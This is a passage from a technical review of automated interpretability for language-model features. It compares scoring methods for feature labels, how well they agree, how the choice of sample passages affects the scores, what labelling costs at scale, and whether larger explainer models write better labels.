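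In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and each passage into vectors. The score is their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and phrased the label as a search query. This works for topics but poorly for grammar. One feature was active on words such as "plus", and its label described logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs that contains "plus" isn't similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions. A label about verbs and prepositions of movement scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation, because the passages tended to mention motion but the simulation scorer predicted activity on the wrong words.

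Surprisal scoring measures whether the label helps a model predict the passage. For a passage x and a label z, the number is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that a base model, one without chat training, assigns to the passage after reading a description, and z₀ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make active passages more predictable and leave inactive ones as they were. But the number adds up the change over every token, so a label that captures the general topic can do well even if it is wrong about which word activates the feature.

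Like balanced accuracy, AUROC often fails to penalize labels that are too broad. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, AUROC fell for 95% of neurons when they deleted half of the concept's items, but for only 59% when they doubled the number of items.

### Scores based on what a feature does

All of these methods test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or might count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

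OpenAI's 2023 project had a test for this, called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht set out in full. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the ones the scorer predicted, run the subject model, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from the originals. They then do the same with the neuron fixed at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations / shift with the average activation)

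Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the shift, and is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. The method took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation as a stand-in. Huang and colleagues ran a related test of whether a neuron carries a concept. They set the neuron to the value it takes on a different input and counted how often the model's behaviour changed as the label predicted.

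Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, is for output features, whose effects are easier to describe than the text that activates them. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of its input. To label such a feature, the explainer sees which next tokens became more likely when the researchers strengthened it. They then score the label z in three steps:

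1. They take 30 prompts, each cut off at the first token that activates the feature.
2. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
3. A scorer reads each text, followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and calculates the probability that the label comes next.

The score is the average gain in the label's log probability:

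S = average of [ log p(z | text with the feature strengthened) − log p(z | normal text) ]

A score of zero means strengthening the feature made the label no easier to guess. Strengthening a feature enough could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be very easy to label, so the researchers compare features only at a fixed strength. They define strength as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and the altered ones.

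Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that seem impossible to label may therefore only need a different kind of label. But intervention scoring doesn't detect a label's errors about which inputs activate the feature, because the scorer never has to tell active passages from inactive ones.

### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the five input-based scores on 800 labels for features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two scores rank the labels in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last row compares each score with human ratings of a separate set of 81 labels.

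| | Fuzzing | Simulation | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | | | | |
| Detection | 0.73 | 0.44 | | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.71 | | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.79 | |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree well because both depend on picking the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores agree because they depend on picking the right passages. Simulation and surprisal scores are almost uncorrelated, so a label near the top of one ranking could be anywhere in the other. Part of the disagreement comes from the model used for scoring. On a smaller set of 100 labels, simulation agreed somewhat better with every other test when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator.

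The human raters read passages and gave each label one of four ratings, from unrelated to the text up to a description of what activates the tokens. They rated 700 passages, at least five per label. With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance, but embedding and surprisal are clearly further from human judgment. The ratings are also a weak check on broad labels, because raters could not use any of the four options to record that a label would fit many passages that do not activate the feature. The label "stop" could therefore get the top rating from people too.

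Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. Fuzzing and detection are useful together because a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label has the right words but the wrong contexts. But broad labels like "stop" pass both tests.

### How the choice of passages changes the result

Random text rarely activates a feature, so researchers have to pick out passages that do. If they take only the passages that activate it most strongly, they can't tell whether the label also covers the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues instead sort the activating passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and take ten from each. They combine these 100 passages with 100 that don't activate the feature.

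OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random texts makes simulation scoring more lenient. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, doubling the number of inputs the concept covered lowered the score for only 60% of neurons, compared with almost 100% on a fair sample. With this mixture, a scorer can also raise the score by recognizing which texts activate the neuron strongly, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and, for every token in a text, predicted the neuron's true average activation on that text. These predictions scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. They used information that GPT-4 didn't have, but they show how high a score is possible without identifying which tokens matter. Fuzzing sets can also reveal answers, for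 example through the positions of the marks.

The passages that the explainer reads matter as well. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for the same features from three kinds of sample and scored them all on passages from the whole range of activation. These are the median scores:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
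| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The medians differ by only a few hundredths, but individual features can differ far more. When the explainer was given only the strongest passages for one feature in layer 8, it wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. This label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label that mentioned these words scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the scorer rejected every negative item, a fuzzing score of 0.80 means that it accepted only 60% of the positive ones, compared with 90% for the wider label. The narrow label might have scored perfectly on a test that used only the strongest passages.

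For a feature in layer 32, the order reversed. The explainer's label from the strongest passages was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both tests. Its label from the whole range was about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI observes that weak activations tend to have less to do with what a feature mainly represents, so a sample that includes many of them can hide the pattern. Neither way of sampling is best for every feature. A laboratory could write both labels and keep the one with the higher score, but it would have to produce twice as many labels, and the tests it used to choose between them would still favour broad ones.

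Scores also change when researchers repeat a test with new passages of the same kind. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a value around 0 means the old score doesn't help predict the new one. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B, two open models.

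| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a label is phrased. But when new passages were drawn, the ten highest-scoring features on each test overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Much of a label's apparent quality therefore depends on which passages happened to be drawn. Some change between sources is legitimate, since a feature for computer code may be hard to test on Wikipedia, but the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

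Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score for Pythia-160M staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text. A laboratory can therefore estimate how good its labels are overall from fairly few passages per feature, but it needs many more to decide which labels to trust. If a label's true detection score is 0.75, a test with 10 active and 10 inactive passages is typically off by about 0.10. With 100 of each, the error falls to about 0.03, but the scorer has to read ten times as much text.

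## What labelling and checking a dictionary costs

A laboratory that wants a labelled dictionary pays for three things. It runs the subject model over a large body of text to find activating examples, it pays an explainer to write the labels, and it pays a scorer to test them. For n features:

total cost = finding examples + n × (writing one label + scoring one label)

Boggust and colleagues give a formula for the price of writing:

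cost of one label = P(in) × (instruction tokens + example tokens) + P(out) × label tokens

P(in) and P(out) are the explainer's prices per token read and per token written. The cost of scoring follows the same formula, with more text to read. The subject model's size isn't in the formula, because a 32-token passage costs the same to read whether it activates a GPT-2 feature or a GPT-4 feature. A larger subject model makes labelling more expensive only if researchers use a dictionary with more features for it, or if its features need a better explainer.

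### Finding the examples

The subject model's size does affect the cost of finding examples. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. The SAE encoders do the same for each of their weights, and every feature has one weight for each number in the activation vector:

operations ≈ 2 × tokens × (model parameters + features × vector length)

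Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and activation vectors of 3,584 numbers. With 131,072 features per layer, its encoders have about 20 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. Running the model and encoders over the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization Transluce, reports that labelling all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, took 2,891 hours of GPU time. That time cost $5,174, or $1.79 an hour. If a GPU at that price performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, finding examples for all 5.5 million Gemma features takes less than two hours and costs about $3.

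Processing the same corpus would cost about $1,700 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a billion features. Almost all of that is for the encoders, so even for a model this large, the number of features affects the cost more than the size of the model does.

Finding examples is the smallest of the three costs for ordinary features, but it can be expensive for very rare ones. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the search takes 4,000 times as much text as in the estimate above and would cost nearly $7 million. A more efficient way of computing the activations might reduce this, and explainers that work from a feature's direction without example texts would avoid the search.

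### Writing the labels

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that a million labels would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's small model, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each request had about 960 tokens of instructions and examples, and each label was about 30 tokens long.

Human annotators cost far more. The expert annotator Choi and colleagues used took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so a million labels would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) paid volunteers about $16 an hour to interpret features of vision models. At that rate, which is surely too low for an expert, the million labels would cost roughly $960,000.

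Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million labels at $200 with Llama 3.1 70B, which looks too low. Their scoring prices imply a rate of about $0.34 per million tokens, and the explainer reads 40 examples of 32 tokens for each label. Those 1,280 tokens alone would cost $435 per million labels. Adding 400 tokens of instructions and a 30-token label, about the lengths EleutherAI measured, brings the total to roughly $580. The $200 figure may come from EleutherAI's earlier setup, in which the examples for each label averaged 566 tokens in total. At the same rate, those tokens and the label would cost $203 per million labels.

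An error of this size matters less than the choice of prompt. Boggust and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o mini to label a GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 features in their structured notation would cost $65. That is $2,600 per million features, or 16 times EleutherAI's figure for the same explainer at the same price per token. Their prompts must have been much longer, at roughly 17,000 tokens per label. They assumed no discount for repeated instructions, so the true cost could be lower. Switching to GPT-4o multiplied their estimate by 17, so a long prompt can raise the cost about as much as a much stronger model.

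Some methods also call the explainer many times. Choi and colleagues sampled 25 drafts for each label and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They wrote two labels per neuron, because neurons in Llama can have negative activations as well as positive ones. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that goes through four rounds of proposing a label, running test sentences through the subject model and revising the label. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, and costs 34 times as much as asking once. The table gives approximate costs per million labels, calculated from these figures.

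| Method | Explainer | Cost per million labels |
|---|---|---|
| One request, short prompt | GPT-4o mini | $160 |
| One request, short prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | $580 |
| One request, short prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| One request, long prompt | GPT-4o mini | $2,600 |
| One request, long prompt | GPT-4o | $43,500 |
| Four rounds of revision | GPT-4o mini | $6,000 |
| Four rounds of revision | Frontier model | up to $125,000 |
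| Best of 25 drafts | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | $17,400 |

The cost of a label therefore has no single value. The most expensive entry costs almost 800 times as much as the cheapest, and a laboratory could shift its cost per label across most of that range without changing the number of features.

### Scoring the labels

In EleutherAI's table, scoring on five passages per feature costs $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than writing the labels. With 100 passages, the prices rise to $2,500 and $50,800 for each test, about 15 times the price of writing the labels. The headline estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features appears to cover one label and one five-passage test per feature. Scoring on 100 passages would raise it to about $81,000.

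Paulo and colleagues give prices for 100 passages. These are their estimates for 100,000 features:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation gets the predictions for every token from a single pass over the text. It needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which companies don't provide for the strongest closed models. Using Claude as a simulator therefore requires the token-by-token version. Embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 features, far less than any test in the table, because a small model reads each passage once.

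As scorers, Llama and Claude gave the same labels similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the fair comparison is between detection and fuzzing on Llama and simulation on Claude. On that basis, token-by-token simulation costs more than 300 times as much as either detection or fuzzing. OpenAI called its 2023 procedure "quite compute intensive".

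Scoring labels with both detection and fuzzing costs $12,640 per million features with Llama 3.1 70B. That is 63 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues give for writing the labels and 29 times the $435 that the examples alone would cost. Their experiments used 200 passages per feature, which doubles the scoring cost.

Part of this cost is wasted on repeated instructions, which the scorer reads again with every group of five passages and which make up about 70% of the tokens in detection and fuzzing. Many providers charge less for repeated text, but even if they charged nothing for it, the two tests would still cost about $3,700 per million features, more than eight times the price of reading the examples to write a label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, which used GPT-4.1 and 40 examples per label, the actual cost of scoring labels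 was nine times that of writing them.

Choi and colleagues are the exception, since they spent more on writing labels ($15,951) than on scoring them ($5,174). Writing cost more because they drafted every label 25 times, and scoring cost less because they trained a small model to do it. That model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, predicts a neuron's activation on each token directly. It needs no worked examples in its prompt and processes each passage once. Scoring a million drafts on 25 passages each cost about $226, so using 100 passages each would cost about $900. All-at-once simulation with Llama 3.1 70B costs $36,000 for the same number of passages, even though those passages are shorter.

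A fortyfold saving would let a laboratory check many more labels on the same budget. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training may teach a scorer to exploit patterns in the labels that no human reader would notice. It could then give high scores to labels that people find uninformative. A laboratory could guard against this by having a scorer without this training score a sample of the labels. Choi and colleagues did so for 100 neurons, and their labels still scored slightly higher (0.38) than a human expert's (0.34).

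Tests of what a feature does are the only ones whose computation per feature rises with the size of the subject model, because they require running that model separately for each feature. Intervention scoring takes 60 continuations per feature, plus a search for the right intervention strength. Each of those runs takes about 45 times as much computation for a 405-billion-parameter model as for a 9-billion-parameter one.

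### From a million features to a billion

The next table extends the estimates to larger dictionaries. The estimates are for one label per feature, written from 40 examples and then scored by detection and fuzzing on 100 passages each. The open model is Llama 3.1 70B at $0.34 per million tokens. The frontier model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the prices EleutherAI used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer prices would change every entry in proportion.

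| Features | Writing, open model | Scoring, open model | Writing, frontier model | Scoring, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $580 | $12,600 | $5,500 | $117,000 |
| 34 million | $20,000 | $430,000 | $190,000 | $4.0 million |
| 1 billion | $580,000 | $12.6 million | $5.5 million | $117 million |

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, spent about $0.0235 per feature on labelling and scoring, or $23,500 per million features. This supports the general scale of the estimates here, since it is somewhat more than the open model would cost and much less than the frontier model would.

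The middle row matches the width of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but about two thirds of that dictionary's features were dead. Labelling and scoring the 11.7 million live ones with the open model would cost about $155,000. An academic group could pay for a million labels and a basic check of each, and a large AI company could easily pay for 34 million. The company could also afford labels for a billion features, even from a frontier model, but spending $117 million to check them would be harder to justify, particularly since detection and fuzzing can pass labels that are too broad.

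### Whether prices fall fast enough

The cost premise holds from a million features to a billion only if each label becomes a thousand times cheaper. Whether that is likely depends on which price one tracks.

The price of a given level of ability falls as newer or smaller models reach it at lower cost. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels that scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for roughly a tenth of the price. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Choi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini needed 50 drafts to reach the score that the ordinary version would reach with about 150. The price of a particular model, however, may not fall. EleutherAI's estimates imply that GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written in July 2024, and Boggust and colleagues report the same prices in 2025.

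The price of the best available model, by contrast, seems to have fallen only a little, though the model itself has improved. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* puts the cost of running InterpAgent with frontier models in 2026 at just under $0.13 per feature, or about $7 per million tokens, input and output combined. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 prices, the same mix of tokens would cost about $8 per million. This comparison assumes that the 2026 estimate used the strongest models then on sale.

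The projected cost of labelling depends on whether a laboratory keeps label quality fixed or always uses the best model. If quality is fixed, the laboratory can switch to any cheaper model that achieves it. A thousandfold reduction in price then takes a little over six years if the price falls threefold a year, and three years if it falls tenfold. If the laboratory always uses the best model, the price barely falls, so its costs grow nearly in proportion to the size of its dictionaries. The argument that labelling will keep up depends on both the low prices of the first case and the improving labels of the second.

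Large savings in the past are also a poor guide to future savings. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own, a reduction of about 150 times. Most of this came from replacing simulation with a less demanding scoring task, a change that a laboratory can make only once. Using GPT-4o mini's token prices for both, EleutherAI puts simulation at $4,700 per million features and its five-passage detection test at $125, a 38-fold difference.

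Reasoning could even raise the price of a label. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and buyers pay for those tokens at the higher rate. In the estimates above, a frontier label costs about $0.0055, and a thousand tokens of reasoning would add $0.015, making it almost four times as expensive. Paulo and colleagues found that asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason first added a lot of computation and didn't significantly improve its labels, so a laboratory might do better to turn reasoning off.

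Difficult features add to this cost. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts protein structure. The language model judging the features wrote an average of 351 tokens per trial for one group of simple, stable features and 473 for the rest. It often reasoned about ambiguous features until it reached the token limit. If larger subject models have more difficult features, the average cost of a label will rise with model size, contrary to the formula at the start of this section.

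### Labelling fewer features

Every cost except the search for examples is proportional to n, so the surest way to save is to reduce n. Labs can leave out features that don't need a language model, score only some of the labels, or wait until a feature matters before labelling it.

Some features are simple enough for a computer program to describe. EleutherAI looked for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It picked out features with at most 20 different tokens among their stronger activations, then put each of those tokens into sentences of 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. If the feature nearly always stays active, a list of its tokens is a complete label and more accurate than what most explainers would write. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 features, many of those in early layers passed this test, but a smaller share did in later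 layers. EleutherAI also screened for features that respond only to a token's position in the text, but these made up less than 0.1% of any layer.

Other filters are meant to predict which features are interpretable. The Boltz-1 project kept only features that reappeared when it trained the dictionary again independently. Judging all 2,048 features would have cost about $420, compared with $43 after filtering. In a trial on 141 features, however, the filter found only about 9 of the 17 that the full search identified. It also needs extra dictionaries, which cost money to train. A simpler filter, based on how precisely each feature picked out one type of amino acid, needed no extra dictionary and found 14 by judging 25 features. That filter works because the researchers knew what kind of feature they wanted, so it would not help find a type that nobody had thought of.

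Scoring a sample of the labels saves the most money. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. With that much variation, 1,000 randomly chosen labels are enough to estimate the average score to within about 0.01. Running both tests on them costs about $13 with the open model or $117 with the frontier model, whether the dictionary has a million features or a billion. A pilot study on vision models by Colin and colleagues supports this approach, since testing more features did more to stabilize a model's overall score than repeating the test on each feature.

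If a sample shows that 10% of the labels in a billion-feature dictionary are wrong, the laboratory knows that about 100 million are wrong, but not which ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to find the worst labels, which a more expensive method could then improve. Screening a billion features this way would cost about $500,000. But embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings, so the screen would miss many bad labels and flag many good ones.

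#### Labels on demand

A laboratory can also wait to label a feature until it becomes active in a case that interests someone. Neuronpedia offers a version of this, with a button on each feature's page for requesting a new label. GPT-4o mini labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "phrases related to pricing, particularly costs per unit".

Gemma 2 9B shows how much this can save. With about 50 active features in each of 42 layers, about 2,100 of its 5.5 million features are active on any one token. Paulo and colleagues list averages for each layer that add up to 1,822, or 0.03% of all features.

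| Features of Gemma 2 9B | Number | Label and score, open model | Label and score, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on one token | 2,100 | $28 | $260 |
| All | 5.5 million | $73,000 | $670,000 |

Labelling only the active features saves less as the text gets longer. A passage of 256 tokens has up to 470,000 activations, although many features are active on several tokens and need only one label. About 85% of the features were active at least once over the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. Someone who labels every active feature across a large collection of text will therefore eventually label most of the dictionary.

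Chen and colleagues reduced the number further by labelling only the features that contribute to a particular answer. In one task, a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that can write to several later layers. For each feature, they multiplied the change in its activation between the original sentence and an altered one by its estimated effect on the answer, then kept the features with the largest results.

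Each prompt had between 4,188 and 5,190 feature activations, of which the researchers kept 100. Those 100 reproduced the model's predictions about as well as 4,000 chosen at random. At $0.0235 each, labelling and scoring them costs $2.35 per prompt, compared with more than $100 for the full set. But on the sentence-completion task, the best 100 features recovered on average only 35% of the preference for the right answer in Llama 3.2 1B and 40% in Gemma 2 2B, so even good labels for all 100 would leave more than half of that preference unexplained. Keeping 200 raised the share recovered to 43% and 55%.

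Labelling features on demand suits work that begins with an example, such as explaining an odd answer or finding a feature to suppress. The list of features is short, so it is practical to use a frontier explainer and run several tests on each one.

Other uses need a label for every feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps all 36,864 features in one dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature from 16 passages, and the map places features with similar labels close together. A user can see the main groups of concepts, such as punctuation or programming symbols, and look for isolated features that may be rare. This requires a full set of labels, because a feature could otherwise look isolated only because its neighbours were missing. At EleutherAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o mini, labelling a dictionary of this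 size would cost about $6. The map uses no scores, so a feature with a wrong label appears in the wrong place.

Searching a dictionary for every feature related to a topic, such as deception, has the same requirement. EleutherAI suggests using cheap methods on all features and expensive ones on those that look important. A safety team could label a billion features with an open model for about $580,000, then search the labels for relevant words. If the search returned 10,000 features, checking their labels with a frontier model would cost about $1,200. The check would remove features that the open model had wrongly linked to deception, but it would not recover a deception feature labelled "formal business writing", because the search would not have returned it.

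## Whether larger explainers write better labels

In the 2023 project, more capable explainers wrote labels that scored higher. Scores rose slowly with capability, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and even GPT-4's labels scored lower than those OpenAI paid contractors to write for comparison.

That result is weaker evidence about explainers than it seems. Choi and colleagues report that the project's average score was 0.151, and it labelled neurons. If most of these neurons are too polysemantic for a short description, even a perfect explainer would have scored poorly, and good explainers would have been hard to distinguish from mediocre ones. SAE features are easier to describe, so they make a fairer test of whether larger explainers write better labels.

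### Scores level off at around 70 billion parameters

Paulo and colleagues had three language models and a person label features of Gemma 2 9B. These are the median scores, with a random label for comparison:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
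| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Each fuzzing test had 200 items. The scorer judged about 140 correctly with a typical label from the 8B model, 152 with one from the 70B model, and 150 with one from Claude. Moving from the 8B to the 70B model therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, and moving from the 70B model to Claude, which cost roughly ten times as much, removed none. Scores vary so much between features that chance alone could shift a median by about 0.01 in a sample of 500, so the comparison can't show which of the two stronger models is better. It would probably have shown a gain of 0.03.

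The human labels score the same as the best models' labels on fuzzing and detection but 0.06 higher on simulation, a lead larger than the difference between Llama 8B and Claude. The lead comes from only 100 features, so it could shrink in a larger sample. If it holds up, these features have better descriptions than the ones the models found. The person's labels also score higher on embedding, with a median of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for Llama 70B and 0.64 for Llama 8B, though embedding scores are a poor guide to what human raters think of a label.

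Other comparisons also show that gains shrink as explainers grow, though they don't always stop. EleutherAI ran an earlier version of the experiment on 350 features of GPT-2, 35 of which one researcher also labelled by hand. Better models wrote better labels, with Claude somewhat ahead of the open models. *FADE* (2025) compares six explainers on four measures of label quality. On the measure with the widest spread, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.35, Llama 3.2 3B 0.61, Llama 3.1 8B 0.66, Llama 3.3 70B 0.70, GPT-4o mini 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.73. Most of the gain is between the two smallest models, partly because the 1B model often failed to follow the required format.

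GPT-4o beat Llama 70B on three of the four measures in *FADE*, by 0.02 to 0.07, and lost on the fourth by 0.02. The comparison slightly favored GPT-4o, because the Llama model was compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Using the strongest explainer may still improve labels a little, but much less than avoiding a very weak one does.

Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o and found that the ranking of three labeling methods didn't change. They changed the explainer and the scorer together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a better explainer. It does suggest that a lab can choose its method with a cheaper model and expect the choice to hold for a more expensive one. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of explainer affected a feature's detection score less than the choice of test passages did.

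### What the size of the scorer changes

A label's score depends on the model that reads the label as well as on the one that wrote it. Paulo and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the scorer. Llama 8B has the same medians as a scorer and as an explainer, 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection, which could mean that a single experiment filled both rows. But the researchers did change the roles separately at least once, since an earlier version of the paper has an additional row in which Llama 8B both wrote and scored the labels, with medians of 0.67 on both measures.

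If the scorer's figures come from labels written by Llama 70B, the four combinations give these medians for fuzzing and detection:

| | Scored by Llama 70B | Scored by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by Llama 70B | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Labels by Llama 8B | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.67 |

On this reading, the better labels raise the fuzzing score by 0.06 when the larger model is the scorer but by only 0.03 when the smaller one is, so a weak scorer would hide half of the improvement. The repeated pair could also be a copying error, in which case the top right cell is unknown. The rest of the table would still show that switching to the small scorer lowers the score by 0.03, half the drop on fuzzing from switching to the small explainer.

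EleutherAI also found that smaller scorers gave the same labels lower scores. Scores from different scorers were correlated, so a laboratory could estimate a conversion between them. Without a conversion, laboratories can compare scores only if they used the same scorer. The choice of scorer seems to matter less above a certain size, at least for detection, where Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results.

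### Why the scores might stop rising

Scores could plateau even while explainers keep improving, because of the evidence in the prompt, the wording of the instructions, the scoring or the features themselves. If the prompt or the scoring is the cause, researchers can fix it and stronger explainers will outscore weaker ones, but they won't if the cause is that many features have no short description.

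#### Too little evidence in the prompt

In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each. A feature that depends on text a page earlier will look arbitrary in such short passages, however capable the explainer is, and the researchers expect their method to miss these features. They note that longer passages would require either fewer examples or a much more powerful explainer, so the standard prompt may leave out the very cases in which a powerful explainer would be worth using.

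Giving the explainer more examples does little to improve its labels. Scores stopped improving at about 40 examples, at least for Llama 70B, and *FADE* reports only small gains. Telling the explainer how active the feature was on each token raised the median fuzzing score from 0.75 to 0.76.

The prompt contains no passages on which the feature is inactive. For example, one feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A careful explainer given 40 active passages will find that one of those two words always comes first, but it cannot determine whether "can't stop" would also activate the feature. The phrase might be missing because the feature is inactive on it, or only by chance. A more capable explainer could not determine this either, but a single passage containing "can't stop" would be enough for a weak one to do so.

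EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing in common, and Llama 3 70B could find no pattern in them. The prompt also listed the tokens that the feature makes more likely, including "her", "she" and "herself". From that list, Llama correctly concluded that the feature promotes pronouns for a female subject. Across all the features tested, though, this kind of extra information did not significantly raise scores and often led to vaguer labels.

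*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader complaint, arguing that labels inferred from a feature's observed behaviour are superficial. It proposes training an explainer to read the feature's decoder direction instead.

#### A scorer that can't use a finer label

Suppose that a perfect reader, applying the label, would get a share A of the test items right, and that the scorer independently gives the wrong answer to a share e of all items. On a balanced test, the measured score is then

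measured score = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

If the scorer errs at random on 10% of items, a label that should score 0.80 scores 0.74, and one that should score 0.85 scores 0.78. These errors shrink the difference from 0.05 to 0.04 but don't eliminate it. For scores to stay flat as labels improve, the scorer would have to ignore whatever the better label adds. For example, given the label "verbs of motion in legal documents", it might accept any verb of motion.

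The test items can have the same effect even with a perfect scorer, because random inactive passages barely penalize a broad label like "stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the test harder by adding up to 50 inactive passages per feature on which a different feature with a similar decoder direction was active. A label must describe its own feature closely to score well on these passages. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, scored each other's labels.

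The table of four combinations suggests that a better scorer reveals larger differences between labels. But Claude and Llama 70B give similar detection scores, which suggests that an even better scorer would not help much on that test. The scorer's limits also can't explain why human labels score higher on simulation, because those higher scores show that it can evidently distinguish better labels.

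#### Features with no short description

A short label may not adequately describe a polysemantic neuron. OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that a neuron might also represent a single concept that people have no word for, in which case a short label will fail no matter who writes it.

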